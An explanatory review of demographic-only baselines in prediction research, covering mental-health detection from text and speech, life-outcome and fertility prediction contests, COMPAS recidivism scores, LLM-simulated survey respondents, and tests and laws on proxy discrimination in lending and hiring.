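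Some social media research does include a demographic-only baseline. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* builds three models for each condition: one on Facebook language, one on age, sex and race, and one that averages the probabilities from the other two. The demographic model is a logistic regression. The researchers also tried the more flexible tree-based method they had used for language, and it did no better on demographics. This check reduces the risk that the language model predicts better only because the baseline is too simple.

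*Head versus heart* reports the same comparison for depression and loneliness scores. One of its methods uses BERT, a language model that converts text into numbers reflecting how words are used in context.

| Features | Depression, r | Loneliness, r |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.253 | 0.133 |
| Individual words and short phrases | 0.209 | 0.155 |
| Topics | 0.274 | 0.169 |
| Counts of words in psychological categories | 0.283 | 0.190 |
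| BERT | 0.312 | 0.201 |
| BERT, age and gender | 0.321 | 0.204 |

For depression, the model built on words and phrases does worse than a baseline that uses only age and gender. BERT does slightly better than the baseline.

Squaring each correlation gives a rough measure of how much of the variation in depression scores a model explains. Age and gender explain 6.4%, BERT explains 9.7%, and a model combining all three explains 10.3%. Adding BERT to age and gender raises the figure by about 3.9 percentage points. Adding age and gender to BERT raises it by only 0.6, so BERT's predictions already capture nearly all of the variation that age and gender explain.

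BERT may recognise the writing of young people or women, or it may detect expressions of low mood that are more common in those groups. Comparing posts by people of the same age and gender would help separate these explanations, as it did for faces.

### Depression in recorded interviews

The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC-WOZ) contains recordings and transcripts of interviews by a virtual interviewer, along with the results of a depression questionnaire. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) combines two parts of the corpus into a training set of 142 people. In this set, 24 of the 63 women (38%) were depressed, compared with 19 of the 79 men (24%).

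An accuracy baseline would not reveal this difference. Calling every woman depressed and every man healthy is right for only 84 people (59%), while calling everyone healthy is right for 99 (70%). Sex alone has an AUC of 0.58, so it is a weak shortcut. With so few people, the difference is not quite statistically significant. It may reflect a real difference in how common depression is, and the paper describes it as an imbalance in real-world data.

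The paper tests its models on a balanced set and argues that a model relying solely on gender would do much worse there. That is true, but the overall score is a poor way to detect partial reliance on such a weak signal. By the formula for combining unrelated signals, a voice model that made full use of gender and had an AUC of 0.75 would still score about 0.74 without gender. The model could nevertheless miss depressed men more often than depressed women, so the error rates for each sex would be more informative than the drop in AUC.

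## How much does richer data add when life outcomes and opinions are predicted?

Social scientists who predict school grades, births or opinions often have data that list age, sex and race openly, alongside thousands of other variables. They use the demographic-only baseline to measure how much those other variables improve predictions, whereas lie detection researchers use it mainly to expose a hidden cue.

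### Thousands of variables against four

The Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study of American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Between the birth and the child's ninth birthday, researchers interviewed parents, teachers and children, visited homes and ran psychological tests. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the organisers could run a contest because the data from age 15 existed by 2017 but outsiders had not yet seen them. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict those outcomes for the rest. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

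Two outcomes concerned the child: grade point average (GPA) and grit, or perseverance. Two concerned the household: material hardship and eviction. The last two were whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job in a layoff and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers scored each entry on families it had not been trained on:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the entry) / (squared error of predicting the training average for everyone)

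A score of 0 means the entry did no better than predicting the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The GPA score of 0.19 reduces the typical error by only 10%, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.90.

The organisers' benchmark was a linear or logistic regression on four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her marital status and her level of education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, give the benchmark's scores for the three yes-or-no outcomes:

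| Outcome | Benchmark, R² | Best entry, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Layoff | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Job training | 0.049 | 0.050 |

The best entry's score for eviction is three times the benchmark's, but both are tiny. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. If the best entry's probabilities were accurate on average, its R² of 0.044 means it gave families who were later evicted an average risk of about 10%, and other families about 6%.

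Domingue and colleagues propose another way to express such gains, called the vigorish, which is how much someone with the better predictions would expect to win per dollar bet at odds set by the weaker ones. Someone using the best entries to bet against the benchmark would expect to win one cent per dollar on layoffs, half a cent on evictions and nothing on job training. Salganik and colleagues also report that the benchmark beat many of the 160 entries.

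The benchmark is not a demographic-only baseline, because its fourth variable, hardship at age 9, describes the family's own history and not a group the family belongs to. Earlier hardship is also a natural predictor of hardship at 15. A regression on race, marital status and education alone would probably have scored lower, which would have made the other variables look more useful. The contest therefore shows that thousands of variables add little to three demographic facts and an earlier measure of hardship.

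### Too little information or too few families?

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (prediction − E(Y | X))²

Here Y is the outcome and X is everything recorded about a person. The first part is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. The second is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. An extra variable can only lower irreducible error, but it can raise learning error because the model has to fit more variables with the same number of cases. For GPA, teams had 12,942 variables and only 2,121 children. A small lead over the benchmark could mean that the extra variables contain little useful information,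 or that the teams had too few children to extract the information they do contain.

To look for causes of the prediction errors, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One girl, whom they call Bella, did much worse at school than predicted after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Both events came after the last survey that the models could use. A boy called Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question covered.

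Such stories make irreducible error plausible, but they can't be used to estimate its size because the researchers deliberately chose many children whose outcomes the best model had predicted badly. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. That would happen if the remaining variation were unpredictable, or if every team were limited by the same shortage of data.

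A Dutch contest on fertility, PreFer, largely removed the shortage of data. The LISS Data Archive's *Predicting Fertility (PreFer) data challenge* describes the task as predicting which people aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have a child in the next three years. Teams could use a survey panel that asked people whether they wanted children, or government registers that cover the whole population but don't record this. More than 150 people took part and submitted over 70 models.

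In *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, Sivak and Stulp (2026) report modest accuracy with both sources. The survey models did slightly better than the register models, and combining the best of each helped slightly. Even the best models fell short of the limit that chance in conception and pregnancy would set on accuracy. They conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for poor predictions, which supports the first explanation of the American result. Comparing two rich sources does not measure how much either adds to age and sex. Age alone should be a fairly strong baseline for this task, since far more people have children at 30 than at 18 or 45.

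### Reoffending

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It turns answers to 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, into a score from 1 to 10 (*Understanding risk with FOTRES?*). Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a simple linear model did nearly as well with two features, age and the number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018).

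Only age is demographic. A conviction records something a court found that the person did, so the result does not show that COMPAS can be matched by group membership. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* gives counts for 7,214 defendants in the COMPAS data, 48% of whom reoffended within two years. They allow a rough separation. Each rule below predicts reoffending for the group named and no reoffending for everyone else:

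| Who is predicted to reoffend | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 51.9% | 0.50 |
| Men | 52.8% | 0.54 |
| People aged 18 to 20 | 53.6% | 0.52 |
| African Americans | 57.1% | 0.57 |
| People with a juvenile record | 58.3% | 0.57 |
| People with any prior record | 59.3% | 0.60 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that "yes" and "no" are swapped for criminal history in the published table. If the table were correct as printed, 87% of the defendants would have a juvenile record, and those with a record would reoffend less often than those without one.

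Predicting reoffending from sex alone is less than one percentage point more accurate than predicting that nobody will reoffend, while predicting it from whether a defendant has a prior record is seven points more accurate. The age rule understates how well age predicts reoffending, because only 220 defendants were under 21, although 79% of them reoffended. A baseline that used exact ages would score higher. Race predicts reoffending almost as well as a criminal record in these data, which raises a question about discrimination that measuring accuracy can't answer.

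COMPAS is right about 65% of the time. Farid said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that more complicated algorithms never improved on predictions from age and prior convictions. He took this to mean that there was no further signal to find.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial rebuttal. On 1,000 cases from the COMPAS data, a logistic regression on five facts (sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences) was 68% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But those data contain little else about each defendant, so they are a poor test of whether richer data would help. In two other datasets, adding ten risk factors, including employment, education and substance use, barely changed accuracy but raised the AUC.

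The two metrics disagree because reoffending was rarer in these datasets, at 29% and 9%, and a better ranking barely raises accuracy when one outcome is rare. In the 9% dataset, the half of people the fuller model ranked riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison. An apparent limit on accuracy can therefore come from the metric as well as the data.

Most of the reply concerns Dressel and Farid's other claim, that people recruited online predict as well as COMPAS. Lin and colleagues reproduced this result under the original conditions. In the other three datasets, algorithms did better than people, especially when participants were not told after each case whether they had been right.

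### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers increasingly ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. The simplest method puts a demographic profile in the prompt and asks how such a person would respond. A "digital twin" is given much more information about one real person, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of earlier survey answers. The model given only demographics then serves as the baseline. Unlike the baselines above, it is usually not fitted to the participants' answers and relies on what the language model has already learned about people of that description.

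Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested both methods on 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, covering life history and views on society, then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Two weeks later, everyone answered the survey again. In the 2026 version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict each person's answers to 150 questions:

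| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic agents scored only about one point higher than always guessing the most common answer. The interview added another nine points. Agents given both the interview and the survey closed 65% of the gap between the demographic agents' score and people's consistency in their own answers.

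A language model may be wrong about how demographic groups answer, which could weaken the baseline and exaggerate this gain. Park and colleagues tested something close to this by training a smaller open model on other participants' answers. It reached 62.2% with demographics alone and 75.2% with interviews and surveys. Training on these groups' actual answers therefore helped the baseline little, and most of the gap comes from information about the individual.

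The team removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions. If the demographic agents would have matched 60% of those answers anyway, reading them off the transcript could explain up to four points of the nine-point gain. The rest requires inference, such as deducing that a full-time student has no supervisor at work. Agents given only a fifth of the transcript reached 67.1% accuracy, so most of the benefit doesn't require the full two-hour interview.

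Interview and survey answers about people's lives and opinions apparently did little to help predict their choices in economic games, where they divided or invested real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for agents given demographics and 0.29 for agents given the interview and survey, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice.

Studies often divide an agent's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which can make the demographic baseline look impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes normalised scores of 0.83 for interviews and 0.74 for demographics from an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues. In the current version, giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5 = 0.75, so the 0.74 does not show that a demographic profile recovers three quarters of a person's opinions. Normalised scores should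 therefore be reported with their own chance level, just as accuracy should.

### Copying the group or the person

Suppose that 60% of retired women in a town support a new tax. An agent that answers "support" for each of them is right for 60% of them, but it makes the group look unanimous and can't tell supporters from opponents. If a twin with hundreds of personal details does no better than such an agent, it is probably reproducing a group's typical answer rather than the views of the person it is meant to represent.

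In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found almost no gap between richer data and demographics alone on one measure. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the same person in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did.

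| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 background attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant (p = 0.37), but the correlation was clearly higher for the full twins. Peng and colleagues show how both can be true with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic agents might predict 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. The extra answers therefore carried a little information about individuals. Based on the squared correlations, the full twins explain 3.9% of the variation between people and the baseline explains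 2.1%.

The baseline is also stronger than a purely demographic one, because its 14 attributes include political party, ideology and religious attendance, which are closer to opinions than to demographics. Like the fourth variable in the Fragile Families benchmark, these attributes make the richer data look less useful than it would look against a baseline of only age, sex and race.

Peng and colleagues found that the full twins' answers were closer to the demographic agents' answers (an average distance of 0.132) than to real people's answers (0.252), which they see as further evidence of stereotyping. But an ideal predictor could show the same pattern. If demographics explain 5% of the variation in an answer and all recorded information together explains 20%, the best possible prediction differs from the demographic prediction by 15% of the variance, in squared distance, and from the real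 answers by 80%. The real answers will usually be further away because people vary in ways that no record captures.

An agent's agreement with a person on multiple-choice questions is more informative when we know how consistently that person answers. In a subset of 200 people, Park and colleagues found that people agreed with themselves on 80% of questions. Demographic agents matched their own person on 61%, and agents with interview and survey data did so on 73%. The demographic agents matched an agent with no personal information on 75% of questions, compared with 64% for the agents with richer data. The demographic agents' answers also varied too little, with a standard deviation 0.70 times that of the real sample, compared with 0.87 times for the agents with richer data.

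The two studies used different models, but the choice of questions probably explains much of their disagreement. Park and colleagues predicted opinions from interviews and surveys about similar subjects, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Peng and colleagues' results remained modest when they tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. This explanation also fits the economic games, where Park and colleagues predicted a different kind of behaviour and richer data lost its advantage. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) applies the same control to retirement attitudes, comparing agents given only demographics with agents also given survey answers.

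### When a strong baseline is not a fault

A face photograph or voice recording is supposed to provide evidence that a date of birth does not. A social survey is different, because age, education and family background are part of what it is meant to study. If they predict an outcome well, that may be because society is divided along those lines.

Domingue and colleagues predicted party loyalty in the United States from age, sex and race, using General Social Survey data going back to the 1970s. The vigorish over knowing only each party's share was 0.026 in 1976 and 0.256 in 1991, and has been roughly 0.15 to 0.2 since 2000. The 1991 figure is equivalent to replacing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time with one that does so 64% of the time. The three attributes became far more informative because the parties' supporters had changed. A researcher predicting party from people's writing would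 therefore have faced a much stronger demographic baseline in 1991 than in 1976, even if the data were collected in the same way.

Salganik and colleagues note that predictable life outcomes can be a sign of social rigidity. If a mother's education and marital status when her child was born largely determined the child's grades 15 years later, a demographic model would be accurate because the child's prospects had been narrow from the start. In the Fragile Families data, the benchmark was nearly as accurate as the best entries, but accuracy was low for both, which suggests limits to prediction rather than a rigid link between background and outcome. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask whether any available model is accurate enough for the decision, and then whether a complex model improves on a simple one by enough to justify its cost.

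## Can the baseline detect proxy discrimination?

Survey researchers keep race and sex in their data, but lenders and employers usually remove them from their models because the law restricts their use. A model without these attributes can still treat groups differently through proxies. The baseline shows only whether proxies could make a model more accurate, not whether they affected decisions about loans or jobs.

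### Why deleting an attribute doesn't remove it

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half from ethnic group A and half from group B, and deletes ethnicity from its files. Postcode and first name remain. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and 80% have a name from a certain list. In group B, both figures are 20%. If postcode and name are unrelated within each group, the applicants divide like this:

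| | Group A | Group B | Share from group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, listed name | 320 | 20 | 94% |
| North, other name | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| South, listed name | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| South, other name | 20 | 320 | 6% |

Guessing "group A" for an applicant who lives in the north is right 80% of the time. For the 680 people whose postcode and name point to the same group, guessing that group is right 94% of the time. The AUC for recognising group A rises from 0.80 with either feature alone to 0.90 with both.

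Two features together can reveal an attribute completely even when neither does so alone. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age establishes someone's sex, but every former pupil over that age is a man.

### Three tests

The baseline predicts the outcome from the attribute. Researchers can also run a reverse test, which predicts the attribute from the task features, and a decision test, which predicts the system's own decisions from the attribute, with or without controlling for legitimate factors.

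Two invented lenders show how the results can differ. Each has 500 applicants from each group. The first lender's applicants are split between north and south as in the table above, and 80% would repay their loans regardless of group, postcode or existing debts. The lender approves everyone in the south but only half of those in the north. It therefore approves 60% of group A and 90% of group B, although both groups would repay at the same rate.

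The second lender ignores postcodes and approves only people without large debts. In both groups, 90% of people without large debts repay, compared with 50% of people with large debts. Large debts are more common in group A (60%) than in group B (20%), so the lender approves 40% of group A and 80% of group B.

| Test | First lender, AUC | Second lender, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: repayment from group | 0.50 | 0.60 |
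| Reverse test: group from the feature the lender uses | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Decision test: approval from group | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Decision test among people with similar debts | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The baseline is at chance for the lender that penalises group A without reason, and above chance for the lender that treats people with the same debts alike. The reverse test is high for both because it measures only what a feature reveals. Even the simple decision test doesn't distinguish the two lenders, which requires comparing people with similar debts.

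That comparison depends on which factors count as legitimate. If the first lender persuaded an auditor to compare only people with the same postcode, its AUC would also fall to 0.50, because it treats both groups alike within each part of the city. Large debts could result from earlier discrimination, and accepting them as legitimate would then hide part of the problem. Real lending data raise the same difficulty. Black Americans are more likely than White Americans both to have a mortgage application rejected and to default. In *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024) find that six common definitions of fairness lead to very different conclusions about the market.

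A reverse test that is truly at chance rules out more than a baseline at chance does. If the features contain no information about group membership, even in combination, no rule based on them can approve one group more often than another. Such a result is rare in practice, because networks can recover race even from medical scans, and a loan file usually contains an address, which can help predict race.

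### When the label records past discrimination

Using the baseline means assuming the labels are correct. That is reasonable for loan repayment, at least among people who received loans, but less so for hiring, where models often learn from a company's past decisions.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to a company, and half of each group were qualified. Managers hired 80% of the qualified men, 40% of the qualified women and nobody else. A baseline that uses only sex predicts who was hired with an AUC of 0.62. Men and women were equally likely to be qualified, so this result reflects the managers' decisions.

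A task-feature model can easily beat this baseline and still reproduce the managers' discrimination. A model that ranks applicants only by whether they are qualified predicts the past decisions with an AUC of 0.86. One that also infers sex from the application, and ranks qualified men above qualified women, has an AUC of 0.92. The second model scores higher because the test labels are themselves discriminatory decisions. Matching the test set on sex would remove this advantage, but the labels would still be the managers' decisions, so the company would do better to use another measure, such as how well people perform once hired. That measure is incomplete, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

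### The Federal Reserve definition

Three Federal Reserve economists, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), define a proxy by where its predictive power comes from. In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, they ask whether a variable predicts credit performance within demographic groups or only acts as "a surrogate for group membership". In symbols, X is a pure proxy for the attribute Z if it predicts the outcome Y in the whole population but:

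P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z)

For example, suppose that 60% of group A and 80% of group B repay, wherever they live. With the population in the first table, 64% of northerners and 76% of southerners repay, so postcode predicts repayment. Postcode doesn't predict repayment within either group, so all of its predictive power comes from its correlation with ethnicity.

A pure proxy can predict the outcome only if the attribute does, so if the best possible baseline performs at chance, there are no pure proxies for that attribute. The first lender uses postcode even though it doesn't predict repayment, so postcode is not a pure proxy in that case.

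To apply the definition, the economists built a credit-scoring model from the records of about 232,000 people, then re-estimated it with race, sex or age held constant. The weights hardly changed when race or sex was held constant, but they did change when age was. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), an earlier analysis of the same data, had already identified the average age of a person's credit accounts as a possible problem. Dropping that variable raised the scores of people under 30 with clean credit records by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale.

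The re-estimation showed that, by this definition, the original model had been slightly unfair to older people, although the variable had seemed to treat young people unfairly. Among people of the same age, a long credit history predicted good repayment more strongly than it did in the whole population. With age held constant, the gap between the weights for a typical older person's history and a typical younger person's widened from 0.72 to 0.97, and older people's scores rose. A simple correlation between account age and personal age could not have revealed the direction of the effect.

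Upstart, an online lending company, describes a similar check in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*. It measures how well each variable predicts default or early repayment, then repeats the measurement within a demographic group. It treats a variable that loses most of its predictive power there as a possible proxy.

### What a single value reveals

A researcher at the same company has since proposed a definition that ignores the outcome. Nirek Sharma, who is not the Sharma behind the matched erasure test, published *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) in November. The paper's "distributional proxy test" is a version of the reverse test that examines one feature at a time and looks for its most revealing value. It flags the feature if, for some value or range of values, the share of people from a group reaches a threshold T:

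T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B, the required strength of evidence, is the factor by which a value must multiply the odds of belonging to the group. Sharma mostly uses B = 19, which gives a threshold of 95% for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 3%, the odds would have to rise about 614-fold to reach a fixed threshold of 95%, so the formula lowers that group's threshold to 37%.

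Sharma tested this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. It covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The AUC in the table measures how well the value alone separates the group from everyone else.

| Value and group | Share from the group | Threshold | AUC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Husband", men | 100% | 97.5% | 0.80 | Yes |
| Married and living with a spouse, men | 88.9% | 97.5% | 0.73 | No |
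| Household servant, women | 94.2% | 90.4% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Born in Haiti, Black people | 96.0% | 66.8% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Born in Japan, Asian and Pacific Islander people | 57.6% | 37.9% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Born in the United States, Asian and Pacific Islander people | 1.0% | 37.9% | 0.81 | No |

Being born in Haiti predicts a person's race almost perfectly in this data, but only 75 people were born there, so that birthplace barely affects an AUC calculated over everyone. A model could treat those 75 people differently while an ordinary reverse test on that birthplace stayed near chance.

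The last row shows the opposite weakness. Knowing whether someone was born in the United States helps a lot in predicting whether they are Asian or Pacific Islander, but the test doesn't flag birthplace because being born there makes this less likely. AUC also does poorly in the paper partly because of how Sharma calculated it. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but 96% of a narrow band in the middle of a feature's range. Ranking people by the feature's raw value gave an AUC of 0.52. A model that could pick out the band would have reached about 0.74.

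The verdict also depends on B, which the lender chooses. In Californian census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12% of people overall. Sharma flagged education as a proxy using B = 3, but education would have passed easily with B = 19.

Sharma proposes adjusting such a feature instead of deleting it. A second model uses the applicant's other features to shift its value so that it reveals less about the group. Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887, and one type of adjustment avoided 51% to 89% of that loss at settings that substantially reduced what education revealed about the group. Sharma notes that Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

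The test can miss the combinations of features that make deletion ineffective. In the postcode example, living in the north multiplies the odds of belonging to group A by 4, and so does having a listed name. Together they multiply the odds by 16. With B set at 10, each feature would pass on its own, but the pair would fail. Sharma acknowledges this limit and suggests that lenders also compare outcomes between groups.

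### An audit of individual decisions

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) applies a form of the decision test to one applicant at a time. The audit sets the applicant's protected attributes, and any proxies the auditor has listed, to the values of a favoured group. It leaves everything else unchanged and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, the audit flags it for human review.

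Barach had no access to commercial hiring software and instead audited logistic regressions trained on public data. One used the Adult data, with high income as a stand-in for being selected by an employer, and another used COMPAS data on reoffending. The Adult model had sex, race and whether the person was over 40 as inputs, so the experiment tested the open use of protected attributes more than the use of hidden proxies. It also had the label problem. In the Adult data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, which gives sex alone an AUC of 0.62.

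The model selected women at 7.8% of the rate for men. Changing the protected attributes altered 8.0% of its decisions. The size of the score change identified these decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership. This comparison favors the score change, because the same rescoring determines which decisions count as altered. An auditor who has both scores can see directly which decisions changed.

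Reversing all the flagged decisions raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449. This is still below 0.80, the usual American rule of thumb for adverse impact. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features classed as merit, such as education and working hours, which are related to sex and race.

However, most of the reversals were selections that became rejections. These must have made up 7.1% of all decisions, because only 0.9% went the other way. The share of people selected would have fallen from 12.8% to 6.6%. Age is a likely reason. Barach classes people over 40 as disadvantaged, in line with American age-discrimination law, but older workers tend to earn more, so recording them as younger would lower their scores.

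### Where the definitions disagree

The same feature can be a proxy under one definition and acceptable under another:

| Feature | Federal Reserve definition | Sharma's test | Barach's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode that predicts repayment only through ethnicity | Proxy | Passes at B = 19, since it multiplies the odds by 4 | Proxy only if the auditor lists it |
| Education | Not a pure proxy if it predicts income within each group | Proxy at B = 3, passes at 19 | Merit |
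| "Husband" | Not a pure proxy if married men earn more than other men | Proxy | Proxy only if the auditor lists it |

Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve definition ties a feature's status to one prediction task, so a variable could be a proxy when predicting default but not when predicting income. This dependence is useful for finding out why a model works, but less useful for someone worried that a lender could identify women from their files, since "husband" and "wife" reveal sex whatever the lender predicts. Barach's audit measures a feature's effect on decisions, which neither of the other definitions does, but someone must first decide which features to change. If postcode is on the merit list, the audit will not detect that it penalises group A.

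### What the law prohibits

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws against discrimination in housing and employment, including age discrimination at work.

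The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped recognising such claims for credit in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the credit law does not authorise them, and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The new official commentary, as quoted by the National Consumer Law Center, still covers neutral criteria that function as proxies if they were "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. None of the three tests measures intention, but a lender that kept using a feature after a test had flagged it might find its motives harder to defend.

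The courts may overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over it on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge.

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination doesn't require intent. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm discriminates directly if it uses a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic and that criterion contributes significantly to a worse outcome for someone. The EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as linked to sex in this way, but has held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. A birthplace in Haiti could therefore fail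 Sharma's test without its use counting as direct discrimination under EU law.

Companies can sometimes justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but they generally can't justify direct discrimination. The court ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums even though gender helps predict claims. A company therefore can't defend using the attribute itself by showing that the baseline is accurate.

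### Testing without the attribute

All three tests require each person's protected attributes, which many companies don't have. Avery and colleagues note that American law prohibits lenders from collecting data on applicants' race with most non-mortgage credit applications, except for limited self-testing. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, add that EU data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. People may also decline to give this information, for instance because they fear discrimination when applying for a job.

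Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates can hide a proxy. In an example from Sharma, an estimator gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%. If 95% of the people in a postcode belong to the group, the average estimate there is 86%, so the postcode appears to fall below a 95% threshold for proxies. Lowering the threshold to 86% corrects this, but the lender needs a sample with known attributes to measure the estimator's errors.

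The correction also assumes that those errors are unrelated to the feature under test. This assumption fails for postcode if the estimator used addresses, because the test would then partly compare postcode with itself. Avery and colleagues avoided the problem by linking credit records to the race, sex and date of birth that people had given the Social Security Administration, a source ordinary lenders can't use this way.
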